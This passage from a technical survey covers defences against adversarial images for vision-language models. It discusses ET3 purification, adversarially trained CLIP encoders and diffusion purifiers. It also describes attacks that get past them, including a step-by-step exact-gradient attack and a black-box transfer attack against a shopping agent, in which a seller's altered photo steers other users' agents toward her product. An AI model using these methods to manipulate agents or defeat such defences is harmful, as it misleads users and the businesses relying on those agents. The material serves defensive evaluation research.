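ET3 doesn't need a separately trained energy network. It gets its energy from CLIP, much as Grathwohl and colleagues got one from a classifier:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\big(f(x)_k\big),$$

where $f(x)_k$ is the similarity between the image's vector and the vector of label $k$. In the LLaVA experiments the labels are the roughly 21,000 entries of ImageNet-21k, a long list of object names and concepts. The energy is low when the image closely matches at least one label. It doesn't depend on the user's question, so the same procedure works for captions and for answers.

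Each step moves the image down the energy gradient and then pulls it back if it has strayed too far:

$$x^{(t)}=\Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\Big(x^{(t-1)}-\alpha\nabla E\big(x^{(t-1)}\big)\Big).$$

The ball $B_\epsilon(x)$ has $\ell_2$ radius $\epsilon$ and is centred on the uploaded image. Mirza and colleagues normally take two steps with a radius of 4 or 5. Changing every colour value of a 224 × 224 image by 4/255 moves it an $\ell_2$ distance of 6.1, so ET3 can move the image almost as far as the attacker can.

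The descent runs through the vision encoder only, so it adds little time. LLaVA-1.5-7B took 593.9 milliseconds per image without it, 607.3 with one step and 640.0 with two, increases of about 2% and 8%. Because ET3 changes the pixels, it also changes the patch vectors that LLaVA's language model takes as input, which CLIPure left unchanged.

It isn't obvious that lowering this energy should correct a mistake. The gradient is

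$$\nabla E(x)=-\sum_k p_k\,\nabla f(x)_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that CLIP gives to label $k$. A step therefore raises the scores of the labels CLIP already favours, and on an attacked image the favourite is wrong.

In one of the paper's examples, a classifier labels an attacked photograph of a green mamba, a snake, as a zucchini. Suppose the probabilities are 60% for zucchini and 40% for mamba, and that the mamba score's gradient is perpendicular to the zucchini score's and three times as long. With $\alpha=0.2$ and a zucchini gradient of length 1, one step raises the zucchini score by 0.12 and the mamba score by 0.72, which puts the mamba ahead with 55%. If both gradients had length 1, the same step would raise the zucchini score by 0.12 and the mamba score by 0.08, making the mistake slightly worse.

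Mirza and colleagues saw the second outcome on clean images. One of their encoders often matched photographs of cats and dogs to labels such as "pet food", and ET3 then amplified the wrong label. With that encoder and the 21,000 labels, ET3 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.7% to 66.2%. With only the ten CIFAR-10 labels, ET3 raised clean accuracy to 80.6%.

### The theorem

The "provable" in the title refers to a theorem about classifiers with two labels. Let $r$ be the score of the true label minus the score of the other one, so $r$ is negative once an attack has succeeded. Let $g$ and $g'$ be the gradients of the two scores, and $p$ and $p'$ their probabilities. If both scores are linear within distance $\epsilon$ of the image, one ET3 step of a suitable size is supposed to produce the true label whenever

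$$\epsilon\|g\|>-2r\qquad\text{and}\qquad p\,\|g\|>C\,p'\,\|g'\|,$$

$$\text{for some}\quad C>\max\left\{\frac{e^{|r|}\,\epsilon\|g\|}{\epsilon\|g\|+2r},\;1\right\}.$$

The first condition requires a budget large enough to raise the true label's score by more than twice its deficit. The second requires the true label to have the longer gradient, even after weighting by probability.

This second condition is very hard for an attacked image to meet. When the wrong label leads, $p'/p=e^{|r|}$, and $C$ must also exceed $e^{|r|}$. The ratio of the true label's gradient length to the other's must then exceed the square of the odds. If the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 75%, the odds are 3 to 1 and the true label's gradient must be over nine times as long. At 95%, it must be over 361 times as long. An attacker who continues after the label has flipped raises the odds, and the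 image soon fails the condition. ET3 can still work on such an image, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

To check the assumption, Mirza and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier to measure the ratio of the weighted gradients on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and attacked versions of them. Many had ratios far above 1, and ET3 classified most of those above 1 correctly. But for a misclassified image, the theorem requires a ratio above $e^{|r|}$, not just above 1. An attacker who knows about ET3 can also look for images where the ratio is low, and the theorem doesn't limit how many there are.

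The paper bases its local linearity condition on earlier findings that robust networks are approximately linear around an image. It also describes a two-layer network that meets both conditions by construction, because the wrong label's gradient is zero. Earlier work had proved that this network withstands large perturbations, so a purifier is hardly necessary for it.

The theorem is also meant to cover images that the classifier already labels correctly, but for these images the proof bounds one term with the wrong sign, and the claim can fail. One counterexample is an "image" with a single colour value and a budget of 1. The true label's score leads by 1 and rises by 1 per unit of colour, while the other label's score rises by 2.5. The weighted gradients are 0.731 and 0.672, a ratio of 1.087, so $C=1.08$ satisfies the conditions. The prescribed step raises the colour value by almost 1,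 which adds about 1 to the true label's score and about 2.5 to the other's, so the classifier then chooses the wrong label.

The argument would hold in this case if the true label were required to have the longer gradient before weighting. It already holds for misclassified images, which matter more for a defence.

### Encoders trained on attacked images

The theorem suggests that ET3 should work best on networks that are already fairly robust. The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which trains it to give the right output on attacked images. For CLIP, each update runs a short attack against the current vision encoder, then adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the attack's effect.

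The two encoders in the LLaVA tests differ in how they measure damage. TeCoA, as Chen and colleagues describe it, uses text as a guide, so that an attacked photograph of a ship still matches the sentence about a ship. FARE needs no labels. It trains the new encoder $\varphi$ to give an attacked image nearly the same vector that the original encoder $\varphi_0$ gives the clean one:

$$\min_\varphi\;\mathbb{E}_x\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi_0(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

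Either encoder can replace LLaVA's own, but both lower its scores on clean images. LLaVA's caption score on clean COCO images was 115.5 with standard CLIP, 102.4 with FARE and 88.3 with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. On TextVQA, accuracy fell from 37.1% to 27.6% with FARE and 20.7% with TeCoA. With either one, though, an attack at 4/255 no longer reduced the scores to almost nothing.

### The defence-aware test

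*Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes attacks on the undefended CLIP model as the standard test for defences of this kind. It argues that this test is realistic because an attacker can download the public model but may not know which defence a company runs in front of it. Mirza and colleagues used that test for most of their results too, but they also ran AutoAttack with BPDA against LLaVA and ET3 together.

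The supplement to *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense* gives results for a total of 200 samples at 4/255. Each figure is an average of two caption scores and two accuracies, so it is useful for comparing columns but has no meaning as a percentage.

| Vision encoder | No ET3 | ET3, unaware attack | ET3, aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 0.9 | 16.7 | 4.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 18.3 | 30.9 | 25.5 |
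| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 17.6 | 28.9 | 25.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 19.7 | 30.9 | 28.6 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 24.1 | 32.8 | 31.0 |

With standard CLIP, ET3's gain fell from 15.8 points to 3.6 when the attacker took ET3 into account. With TeCoA trained at 4/255, the gain fell only from 11.2 to 8.9. By task, the remaining gain was 16.0 points on COCO captions, 10.4 on VQAv2, 7.2 on Flickr30k captions and 2.0 on TextVQA. If the 200 samples were split evenly between the tasks, the TextVQA gain amounts to one question.

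Even in this test, the encoder matters more than the purifier. TeCoA without ET3 scored 19.7, more than four times the score of standard CLIP with ET3 under the defence-aware attack.

One likely reason the gain survives on adversarially trained encoders is that the attacker has little budget to spare. Standard CLIP fails under perturbations much smaller than 4/255, so an attacker can fool it and use the rest of the budget to misdirect ET3's descent, whereas fooling TeCoA takes most of the budget. Mirza and colleagues also point to evidence that adversarial training makes the energy smoother near an image, which would limit how far a small perturbation can turn the gradient.

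Classification results fit this explanation, though all come from attacks unaware of the defence. Mirza and colleagues tested two versions of a smaller TeCoA encoder on 14 datasets at 4/255. ET3 raised average accuracy from 23.8% to 31.9% for the version trained at 4/255, but only from 8.3% to 11.1% for the version trained at 1/255.

*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ET3 on standard CLIP as a classifier. Under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of only 1/255, ET3 raised average accuracy over 16 datasets from 1.0% to 19.6%. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, accuracy with ET3 was at most 0.3% in each of four groups of datasets. So without adversarial training, ET3 can fail almost completely even against an attack that doesn't take it into account.

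ET3 can change single pixels more than the attacker can, but this doesn't explain the LLaVA result. When Mirza and colleagues limited ET3's changes to 4/255 per colour value, the same limit as the attacker's, TeCoA trained at 4/255 scored 28.1 under the aware attack instead of 28.6.

### Signs of a weak attack

The gain could also have survived because the aware attack was weak. On Flickr30k, the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 scored 39.9 under the aware attack and 39.5 under the unaware one, although the aware attack should have been stronger. The difference is tiny and could be chance, but it suggests that the LLaVA test didn't take the lower of the two scores for each image. If it had, the aware score could not have been higher on the same images.

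Mirza and colleagues did count the worse result in a separate test on ImageNet, with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifier. Without ET3, its accuracy was about 35% at 4/255. ET3 raised this to 46.2% under an unaware attack but only to 37.7% under the aware one, which combined BPDA with perturbations made for the classifier alone. The aware attack thus removed about three quarters of the gain, compared with a fifth for LLaVA and TeCoA. The models and tasks differ, so the losses need not match, but the ImageNet test was more thorough, with 1,000 images and five restarts of 100 steps.

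An older defence is also a close relative of ET3. Hedge Defense, one of the nine that Croce and colleagues re-tested, changes the image to increase the classifier's loss summed over every possible label. That sum works out as

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(-f(x)_k+\log\sum_j e^{f(x)_j}\Big)=-K\big(E(x)+\bar f(x)\big),$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the average score over all labels. Hedge Defense therefore lowers ET3's energy plus one extra term.

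On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained classifier with 63.0% robust accuracy appeared to improve to 65.9% with Hedge Defense when the attack ignored the defence. Under BPDA with averaging over the defence's random starting points, accuracy was 61.0%, lower than with no defence. For two other classifiers, the defence gave almost no gain under the defence-aware attack. Hedge Defense takes 20 steps and starts from random noise, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it shows that a gain of this kind can easily disappear when the attack accounts for the defence.

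### Three different scores for the same defence

ET3's results under attacks unaware of the defence also vary widely. Three tests used LLaVA-1.5-7B with its standard encoder, a budget of 4/255 and the same four datasets, and averaged the scores in the same way.

| Test, all with unaware attacks | No defence | ET3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mirza and colleagues, main test, 500 images per dataset | 1.0 | 38.8 |
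| Mirza and colleagues, 200 samples in all | 0.9 | 16.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, 500 images per dataset | 16.2 | 22.0 |

The first two rows come from the same team and nominally the same evaluation settings. The undefended scores agree, but ET3's gain is more than twice as large in the main test. On COCO captions, ET3 scored 61.1 in the main test and 19.2 in the smaller one, a large difference to attribute to a small sample. A one-step version tested in the supplement had an even higher average, 42.3. The two tests agree much better when the encoders are adversarially trained. For TeCoA trained at 4/255, ET3 scored 34.8 in the main test and 30.9 in the smaller one.

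One possible cause is how far each attack went after the answer was already wrong. The main test stops attacking an image once its score is low enough, which may leave a perturbation that a small change to the image can undo. The smaller test may have used perturbations that went further. Croce and colleagues warn of a similar problem with classifiers, where an attack tuned to one model may be a poor test of another.

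The third row comes from the SmoothShift benchmark and isn't directly comparable with the other two, because Chen and colleagues' attack did less damage to the undefended model and their LLaVA read text better before any attack. In their tests, ET3 gained only six points, and it made almost no difference on newer models. TextVQA accuracy at 4/255 went from 4.4% to 4.6% on Qwen3.5 and from 18.3% to 17.8% on InternVL3.5. The difference between models could arise because ET3 needs label vectors that match the vision encoder's output. CLIP's text encoder can provide them for LLaVA, but a vision encoder trained further alongside a language model may no longer have a text encoder that matches it well.

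ET3 did worse still when Wang and colleagues tested captions under M-Attack and FOA-Attack, two recent attacks on large vision-language models. On 100 COCO images attacked at 16/255, adding ET3 lowered LLaVA's score from 21.1 to 19.4 under M-Attack and from 19.1 to 16.7 under FOA-Attack. On clean images, it lowered the score from 100 to 87.2. The budget is four times larger here and a language model graded the captions, so these scores are not on the same scale as the earlier ones.

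### Are two steps too many to differentiate?

Mirza and colleagues say they used BPDA because differentiating through the unrolled steps "leads to gradient shattering and memory instabilities", which would weaken the attack. Both problems do occur in some purifiers, but the claim that either occurs in this one is unconvincing.

ET3 consists of a vision encoder, a log-sum-exp and a projection onto a ball, none of which would shatter gradients. CLIP's transformer encoders use smooth activation functions, and the projection has a derivative everywhere except on the ball's surface. Even a ReLU classifier such as the ResNet-50 keeps some curvature in ET3 because it ends in a smooth function, unlike the energy network in *Stochastic Security*.

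Memory is an even weaker reason. With gradient checkpointing, 1,500 Langevin steps fitted on a 16-gigabyte card. ET3 takes only two steps, through an encoder with about 300 million weights, while any attack on LLaVA must already backpropagate through a language model with 7 billion. The second derivatives add overhead, and the attacker might have to use a slower attention routine because some fast ones in PyTorch don't support them, but neither problem would prevent the attack.

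The protocol that the paper follows supports the same conclusion. Croce and colleagues recommend attacking the whole defence directly where possible, and using BPDA when gradients fail because of non-differentiable parts or too many iterations. When they let gradients flow through another purifier, which takes a single optimisation step, its accuracy was 12.6%, compared with the 65.07% its designers had reported. Part of that drop came from a stronger attack with 100 restarts, but differentiating through the step was evidently not a problem.

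How much an exact gradient would help against ET3 is harder to say. For one step that stays inside the ball, and scores that are locally linear, the purifier's matrix of derivatives is

$$J=I+\alpha\sum_k p_k\,(g_k-\bar g)(g_k-\bar g)^{\top},\qquad \bar g=\sum_k p_k\,g_k ,$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient of label $k$'s score. The extra term magnifies changes that help one likely label against another. This is what lets ET3 strengthen the right label, and it could equally help an attacker strengthen a wrong one. BPDA with the identity drops the term. The supplement says only that the attack used "a stable surrogate", without naming the function.

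In the theorem's setting, with two labels and a loss that depends only on the gap between their scores, dropping the term makes no difference, because the term lengthens the gradient without changing its direction and PGD uses only the gradient's signs. With LLaVA, the loss depends on a whole sentence and the energy on 21,000 labels, so the term can change the direction. Curvature in the encoder adds another term, which the attacker can use to steer ET3's descent towards a wrong label. That term should be smaller for an adversarially trained encoder if such encoders are close to linear. BPDA may therefore be a better approximation for TeCoA than for standard CLIP, and some of the 8.9-point gain may be real.

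An exact attack could not lower the score of standard CLIP much further, since it is already 4.5. For TeCoA, it could reduce the score from 28.6 to near the 19.7 the encoder scores alone, or below it. Four of the nine defences Croce and colleagues examined made an already robust classifier less robust. The attacker would need to set `create_graph=True`, as with CLIPure, but would not need EOT. Running the attack on several hundred images per dataset, and counting the worst result for each image across the exact, BPDA and unaware attacks, would also remove the oddity on Flickr30k.

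## 2026: attacks through diffusion purifiers that protect AI agents

The papers that introduced DiffCAP and ET3 tested them with approximate gradients. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attacked DiffCAP and several other diffusion purifiers with exact gradients. The purifiers protected an AI agent, a model that acts on a user's behalf, as it picked a product from a picture of a web shop. Attacks designed with knowledge of the purifier fooled the agent much more often than attacks designed without it. With one purifier setting, the agent still made the right decision 80.8% of the time, but the attack was short, and the team checked that figure less closely than the others.

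### A seller with one photograph

Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, describe the attacker as a seller on a legitimate shopping site. She uploads a subtly altered photo of her product to get other people's agents to choose it. She can't control where the photo appears on the page or which products are next to it. Buying something is an ordinary action for a shopping agent, so a filter that looks for harmful requests or actions would not catch the attack.

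The right place to click depends on where her photo appears, so she can't optimise for a fixed answer. The attack instead raises the share of the model's visual attention that goes to her photo, averaged over positions and competing products. With a budget of 8/255, four open models chose her product from among five in 83.7% of trials, compared with 20.7% for the unaltered photo. Seip and Hein did not try a diffusion purifier as a defence. They noted that nobody had tested one on screenshots, and they expected it to slow every step the agent takes.

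Lin and colleagues built a similar shop. Each page measures 960 × 540 pixels and shows the name of the requested product above five cards, each with a 176 × 176 pixel photo that covers about 6% of the page. The agent, built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, answers with the number of one card. The attacker alters the photo on one wrong card to try to make the agent choose that card.

The attacker may change each colour value by up to 64 levels, eight times the usual limit. Such changes are visible, though two annotators recognised the altered products at least as accurately as the clean ones. Lin and colleagues argue that a perturbation on a real site will be visible because it has to survive the site's image processing. They simulated this processing by shrinking the photo to half its size, compressing it as a JPEG and enlarging it again. Smooth perturbations fooled the undefended agent on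 41 of 60 pages before processing and on two afterwards. Perturbations optimised to withstand compression, rescaling, blur and noise still fooled it on 31 pages after processing.

### Tiles instead of resizing

The diffusion model in these purifiers works on images of 256 × 256 pixels, and earlier purifiers often resize every input to fit. Resizing a shop page this way would shrink each product photo to 47 pixels wide and 83 high. Lin and colleagues instead cut each page into 15 squares of 256 × 256 pixels that overlap by 32 pixels, purified each square and blended the overlaps.

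Their main purifier comes from *Divide and Conquer* (2025), which adds more noise to the pixels that the protected model focuses on and less to the others. Their version, DC-4, uses a diffusion time of 0.4 for the 15% of the page with the strongest activity in the model's vision encoder, and 0.2 for the rest. With the usual noise schedule, the noise has a standard deviation of about 114 pixel levels in the first region and 75 in the second. DC-4 removes the noise with four network evaluations instead of the original 200. Purifying one copy of a page takes about one second instead of 46, with almost the same accuracy under unaware attacks.

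The team measured how much purification lowers accuracy on clean images from TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in photographs. The table gives the loss in percentage points, with 95% intervals, for the agent's model and an older one.

| Purifier | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DC-4, image resized to 256 × 256 | 35.7 (29.5 to 42.0) | 58.8 (52.5 to 64.7) |
| DC-4, tiled | 4.0 (0.5 to 7.6) | 26.5 |
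| SSNI, tiled | 2.8 (0.4 to 5.5) | 2.1 (−0.4 to 4.8) |
| DiffCAP, tiled | −0.8 (−3.1 to 1.5) | 0.1 (−2.0 to 2.1) |

Resizing destroys small lettering before the purifier adds any noise. In a photograph 1,024 pixels wide, a letter 12 pixels high shrinks to about three pixels. Tiling avoids most of the loss with Qwen3-VL, but with Qwen2.5-VL, tiled DC-4 still lowered the score by 26.5 points (the difference between two figures that Lin and colleagues report), so strong purification can still cause a large loss at full resolution.

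SSNI, which estimates a noise level for each image, and DiffCAP, which adds noise until the image's embedding stabilizes, barely reduced performance on clean images with either model. They also add much less noise and protected the shopping agent far less well. In earlier tests by Fu and colleagues, DiffCAP had lowered LLaVA's accuracy on clean TextVQA images from 37.1% to 28.3%. Tiling may explain why this loss disappeared, but the two tests also used different language models and vision encoders.

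The loss also depends on how the system combines its purified copies. DC-4's loss of 4.0 points came from a majority vote over 20 copies. When Lin and colleagues scored four copies separately and averaged the scores, the loss was 10.8 points. Making 20 copies of a TextVQA photograph one after another takes about 28 seconds, which somewhat supports Seip and Hein's worry about speed. The shopping agent used four copies per decision, or about four seconds.

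### What the seller can do without knowing the purifier

For the unaware attack, Lin and colleagues used the undefended model to make eight perturbations per page, five of them smooth and three designed to survive web processing. They scored each defence on the perturbation that worked best against it on that page. This test is a little harsher than a real unaware attack, since a seller wouldn't know which of the eight to upload.

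DC-4 kept 87.5% of decisions right. Among simple alternatives that reduced accuracy on clean pages no more than DC-4 did, the best was JPEG compression at quality 60, with 40.0%. Stronger compression, at quality 10, reached 68.3% but reduced accuracy on clean pages by 7.5 points instead of 3.0. On 273 new pages, DC-4 kept 83.2% of decisions right, and the best simple alternative kept 44.0%.

DC-4's accuracy was slightly lower, 85.0%, against the three web-proof perturbations alone. True worst-case accuracy over all eight perturbations cannot be higher than over three of them, so differences of two or three points in these results probably reflect the purifier's random draws. JPEG compression, which has no randomness, shows no such reversal.

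Estimating the attack's location or strength did not help the purifiers. Removing the attention mask from DC-4 changed accuracy by only 3.3 points, with an interval that includes zero. Under attack, SSNI kept 56.7% accuracy, while a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy kept 75.0%. SSNI is supposed to add more noise when an image looks attacked, but its estimate for the area around the altered photo rose only from 0.0785 to 0.0793 under the smooth perturbations. The estimator evidently did not distinguish them from ordinary image content.

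An attacker can also prepare for a defence without knowing its exact settings. For JPEG compression, the attacker needs only to guess that it might be heavy. On TextVQA at 8/255, compression at quality 20 kept accuracy at 66.9% against perturbations prepared with simulated compression at qualities from 60 to 95. Adding one perturbation prepared for qualities from 10 to 95 lowered accuracy to 57.1%.

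### Exact gradients through every denoising step

The aware attack optimises the perturbation on the exact page that the agent will see, whereas Seip and Hein's seller does not know exactly what that page will be.

1. Start from a perturbation made for the undefended model.
2. Purify the page twice with fresh noise and compute the loss for the wrong product each time.
3. Backpropagate exactly through the model, the blending of the tiles and every denoising step, with gradient checkpointing.
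4. Average the two gradients and take a PGD step of eight levels, or four after the 40th iteration.
5. Stop after 60 iterations and score the result with new noise.

Lin and colleagues ran this attack once with changes to individual pixels and once with smooth changes. For each page, they counted the worst result among these two runs and the original perturbation, which was made without knowledge of the defense. They used BPDA for JPEG compression. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions, with 95% intervals.

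| Defence | Pages | Unaware attack | Aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 60 | 87.5 (79.2 to 94.2) | 57.5 (45.0 to 70.0) |
| DC-4, stronger setting | 60 | 89.2 (81.7 to 95.8) | 80.8 (70.8 to 90.0) |
| Fixed noise level, 0.2 | 60 | 85.0 (75.0 to 93.3) | 50.8 (38.3 to 63.3) |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0 (25.0 to 65.0) | 30.0 (10.0 to 50.0) |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0 (10.0 to 45.0) | 10.0 (0.0 to 25.0) |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0 (28.3 to 51.7) | 8.3 (1.7 to 16.7) |
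| Added Gaussian noise, 16 levels | 60 | 39.6 (28.3 to 51.3) | 12.1 (5.0 to 20.0) |

Under the aware attack, DC-4 lost 30 points and the fixed noise level lost 34, about as many as JPEG compression. Both still did better than JPEG, mainly because they had started much higher. The stronger setting of DC-4 lost only about eight points. It raises the final noise level outside the mask from 0.2 to 0.3 (from about 75 grey levels to 99) and lowers clean accuracy on shop pages by 5.3 points instead of 3.0.

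DiffCAP drops from five correct pages to two, which is too few for a precise estimate, and it was already failing against the unaware attack. Its minimum noise at this budget has a standard deviation of about 18 levels, which is small compared with a perturbation of 64.

Fu and colleagues found that DiffCAP kept nearly all of LLaVA's caption score under BPDA at 8/255. The shop result doesn't settle whether BPDA overstated DiffCAP's robustness, because it used a budget eight times larger. At 8/255 on TextVQA, Lin and colleagues tested DiffCAP only against attacks that didn't account for the purifier, and its accuracy fell to 60.6%. On the same images, accuracy was 87.6% with DC-4 and 22.8% with no defense. No one has yet reported an exact-gradient attack on DiffCAP at the budget its designers used.

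### How far to trust the surviving decisions

The shop attack runs sixty iterations with two noise draws each, for a total of 120 purifications per perturbation. Du and colleagues used 2,000 per image when they attacked DiffPure with exact gradients. The shop attack is brief by comparison, and Lin and colleagues call the resulting accuracies upper bounds. They checked two of the purifiers further.

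In the first check, they continued the attack on 20 pages to 180 iterations and added a restart with Auto-PGD. Accuracy fell from 97.5% to 95.0% with DC-4 and from 95.0% to 80.0% with the fixed noise level. Accuracy over all 60 pages had been only 57.5% and 50.8%, respectively, so these 20 pages were evidently harder to attack than most. If the stronger attack broke the same share of surviving decisions across all 60 pages, accuracy with the fixed noise level would drop to about 43%.

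More noise draws made little difference. Using eight per iteration instead of two at the end of the longer attack lowered DC-4's accuracy by 2.5 points and did not change the other purifier's. Scoring the finished perturbations on 32 new draws changed the results by at most 2.6 points, so chance in the final scoring doesn't explain why some decisions withstood the attack.

The second check varied the attack budget on ten pages. DC-4's accuracy was 70% at 8/255, 70% at 16/255 and 75% at 24/255, although tripling the budget should lower accuracy. At 128/255, which is enough to turn any photo into flat grey, accuracy was 30% with DC-4 and 35% with the fixed noise level. On a classifier, scores like these would be a well-known sign that the attack is failing.

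In the shop, the sign is less clear because the attacker can't change the photo of the requested product, so she has to make a wrong product's card more convincing than the right product's unaltered one. Even a perfect copy of the right photo might only split the agent's choices evenly. Still, an optimised perturbation as large as 64/255 should often beat a copy, and the check does not show that the attack at that size was close to the best possible one.

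Neither check covered the stronger setting of DC-4, so its 80.8% is the least tested of the high scores. More noise may protect the agent better, but it also makes each gradient noisier, so an attacker who averages only two draws would do worse even if many harmful perturbations existed. A longer attack with more draws would help separate the two explanations.

Even exact gradients also fail to capture part of some purifiers. DC-4's mask takes the top 15% of an attention map, and DiffCAP stops when a similarity score crosses a threshold. Both choices, like the sign function in F3, have a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't use the gradient to work out how to move the mask or stop the noise early. This matters little for DC-4, since removing the mask hardly changed its accuracy under the unaware attack, and the fixed noise level has no such choice to exploit.

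These scores cannot be compared directly with the CIFAR-10 results. DiffPure kept 41.76% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under exact gradients, and DC-4 kept 57.5% in the shop at 64/255, but the CIFAR-10 attacker altered the object that the classifier had to recognise, while the seller alters a competing object. Random guessing also gets 20% of shop decisions right, compared with 10% of CIFAR-10 labels, and DC-4 adds roughly two to three times as much noise as DiffPure did to CIFAR-10 images. The shop figures can be used to compare defences on the same pages and to measure how much each defence loses when the attacker learns about it.

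### The same few pixels

Lin and colleagues found that strongly purifying only the parts of the page an attacker is likely to target would not preserve clean accuracy, because the model needs the same pixels that an attacker would choose.

When they blanked the photo of the requested product, the undefended agent's accuracy fell to 21.0%, about the level of guessing. Blanking one of the other photos left it at 93.5%. On TextVQA, their attack at 8/255 on only the strokes of the text succeeded on 64% of 50 images, compared with 5% of 21 images for an attack on an equal area without text. The text attack had more optimisation steps and a restart, but even with equal effort it succeeded on 50%.

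They then purified parts of the input separately. Purifying only the product photos, which cover about 30% of the page, reduced clean accuracy as much as purifying the whole page. On TextVQA, purifying only the tiles that contain text also reduced it as much as purifying the whole image. In both cases, purifying only the rest of the input lowered accuracy by less than one point. A selective purifier could save computing time, but the accuracy it loses comes from the few letters or product details that the model has to read.

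The overlap is closer for text than for the shop page, where the agent's decision normally depends on the right product's photo and the attacker alters a wrong one. A defender who doesn't know which photo is which still has to purify all five.

Purification also leaves much of a smooth perturbation in place. In the altered photo, DC-4 left a median of 91% of the perturbation's energy, and even a fixed noise level of 0.4 left 62%. DC-4 still restored most decisions under the unaware attack, so it must have disrupted something the perturbation depended on without removing most of the perturbation. An attacker who optimises through the purifier can look for smooth changes that remain both visible and effective after purification, much as Kassis and colleagues did when they broke DiffPure on classifiers.

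### Attackers who cannot compute the gradients

*PureProof* (2026) describes an attack that, unlike the aware seller's, doesn't require having the agent's model and the purifier on the attacker's own computer. The attacker builds a perturbation with a public diffusion model and public CLIP encoders, then relies on it transferring to the real system. She also prepares a target picture showing what she wants the model to describe.

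At each iteration, she adds noise to her image $x$ up to a random time $t$, giving $x_t$, and her diffusion model predicts the clean image in one step:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha(t)}} .$$

Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise. She uses CLIP to compare this prediction with the target picture and changes $x$ to make the two more alike. She goes through the diffusion network only once, which avoids the long backward pass through a whole purifier.

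She also adds fresh noise to the prediction and averages the loss over several noisy versions. If $\ell$ is the loss, $\mu$ the prediction before the fresh noise (with its contrast reduced to match), and $\sigma_t$ the size of that noise, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]\approx \ell(\mu)+\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(\mu),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A perturbation that works only for one exact image sits in a narrow dip of the loss, where the second term is large. Averaging therefore favours perturbations that keep working when a purifier changes the image slightly, which is also the purpose of EOT.

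The tests covered five open vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, and two commercial ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The purifiers included DiffPure and GDMP. Older attacks that ignored purification almost never produced the intended description when a purifier was used. *PureProof* reports that its attack fully succeeded in roughly a tenth to a quarter of cases and at least partly misled the model in about three quarters or more. In one example, GPT-5 described a picture of a green chameleon as a bathroom sink after DiffPure had processed it.

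The supplement also tests an attack that backpropagates through a complete substitute purifier, adapted from the code of Kassis and colleagues. When DiffPure purified the images, the similarity between Qwen3-VL's reply and the target text was 0.363 with that attack and 0.449 with *PureProof*. For LLaVA-1.5, the scores were 0.504 and 0.598. These results are consistent with the evidence that exact gradients make stronger attacks, because the attacker's gradients were exact only for her own copies of the purifier and encoder. A perturbation tuned closely to those copies may fail on the real system.

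GDMP gave the lowest scores of the three purifiers tested for each of the three models compared. It used SSIM guidance, the version that Lee and Kim had found by far the easiest to break with surrogate gradients. The one-step prediction omits that guidance, so the black-box attack probably doesn't exploit this weakness. An attacker without the purifier's gradients can still get past it, but these results are a poor guide to which purifier would best resist an attacker who has those gradients.

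Nobody has yet tried this attack on the shopping agent. The attack used photographs that fill the whole image, whereas the seller controls one small photo on a page she hasn't seen. Seip and Hein optimised their perturbations jointly on three open models. Even without a purifier, the perturbations had almost no effect on the choices of two commercial models. But on fine-tuned versions of the open models, they usually worked nearly as well as perturbations made for a single model. A company that builds its agent on an open model therefore gives the seller much of what she needs, even if it keeps its own version private.
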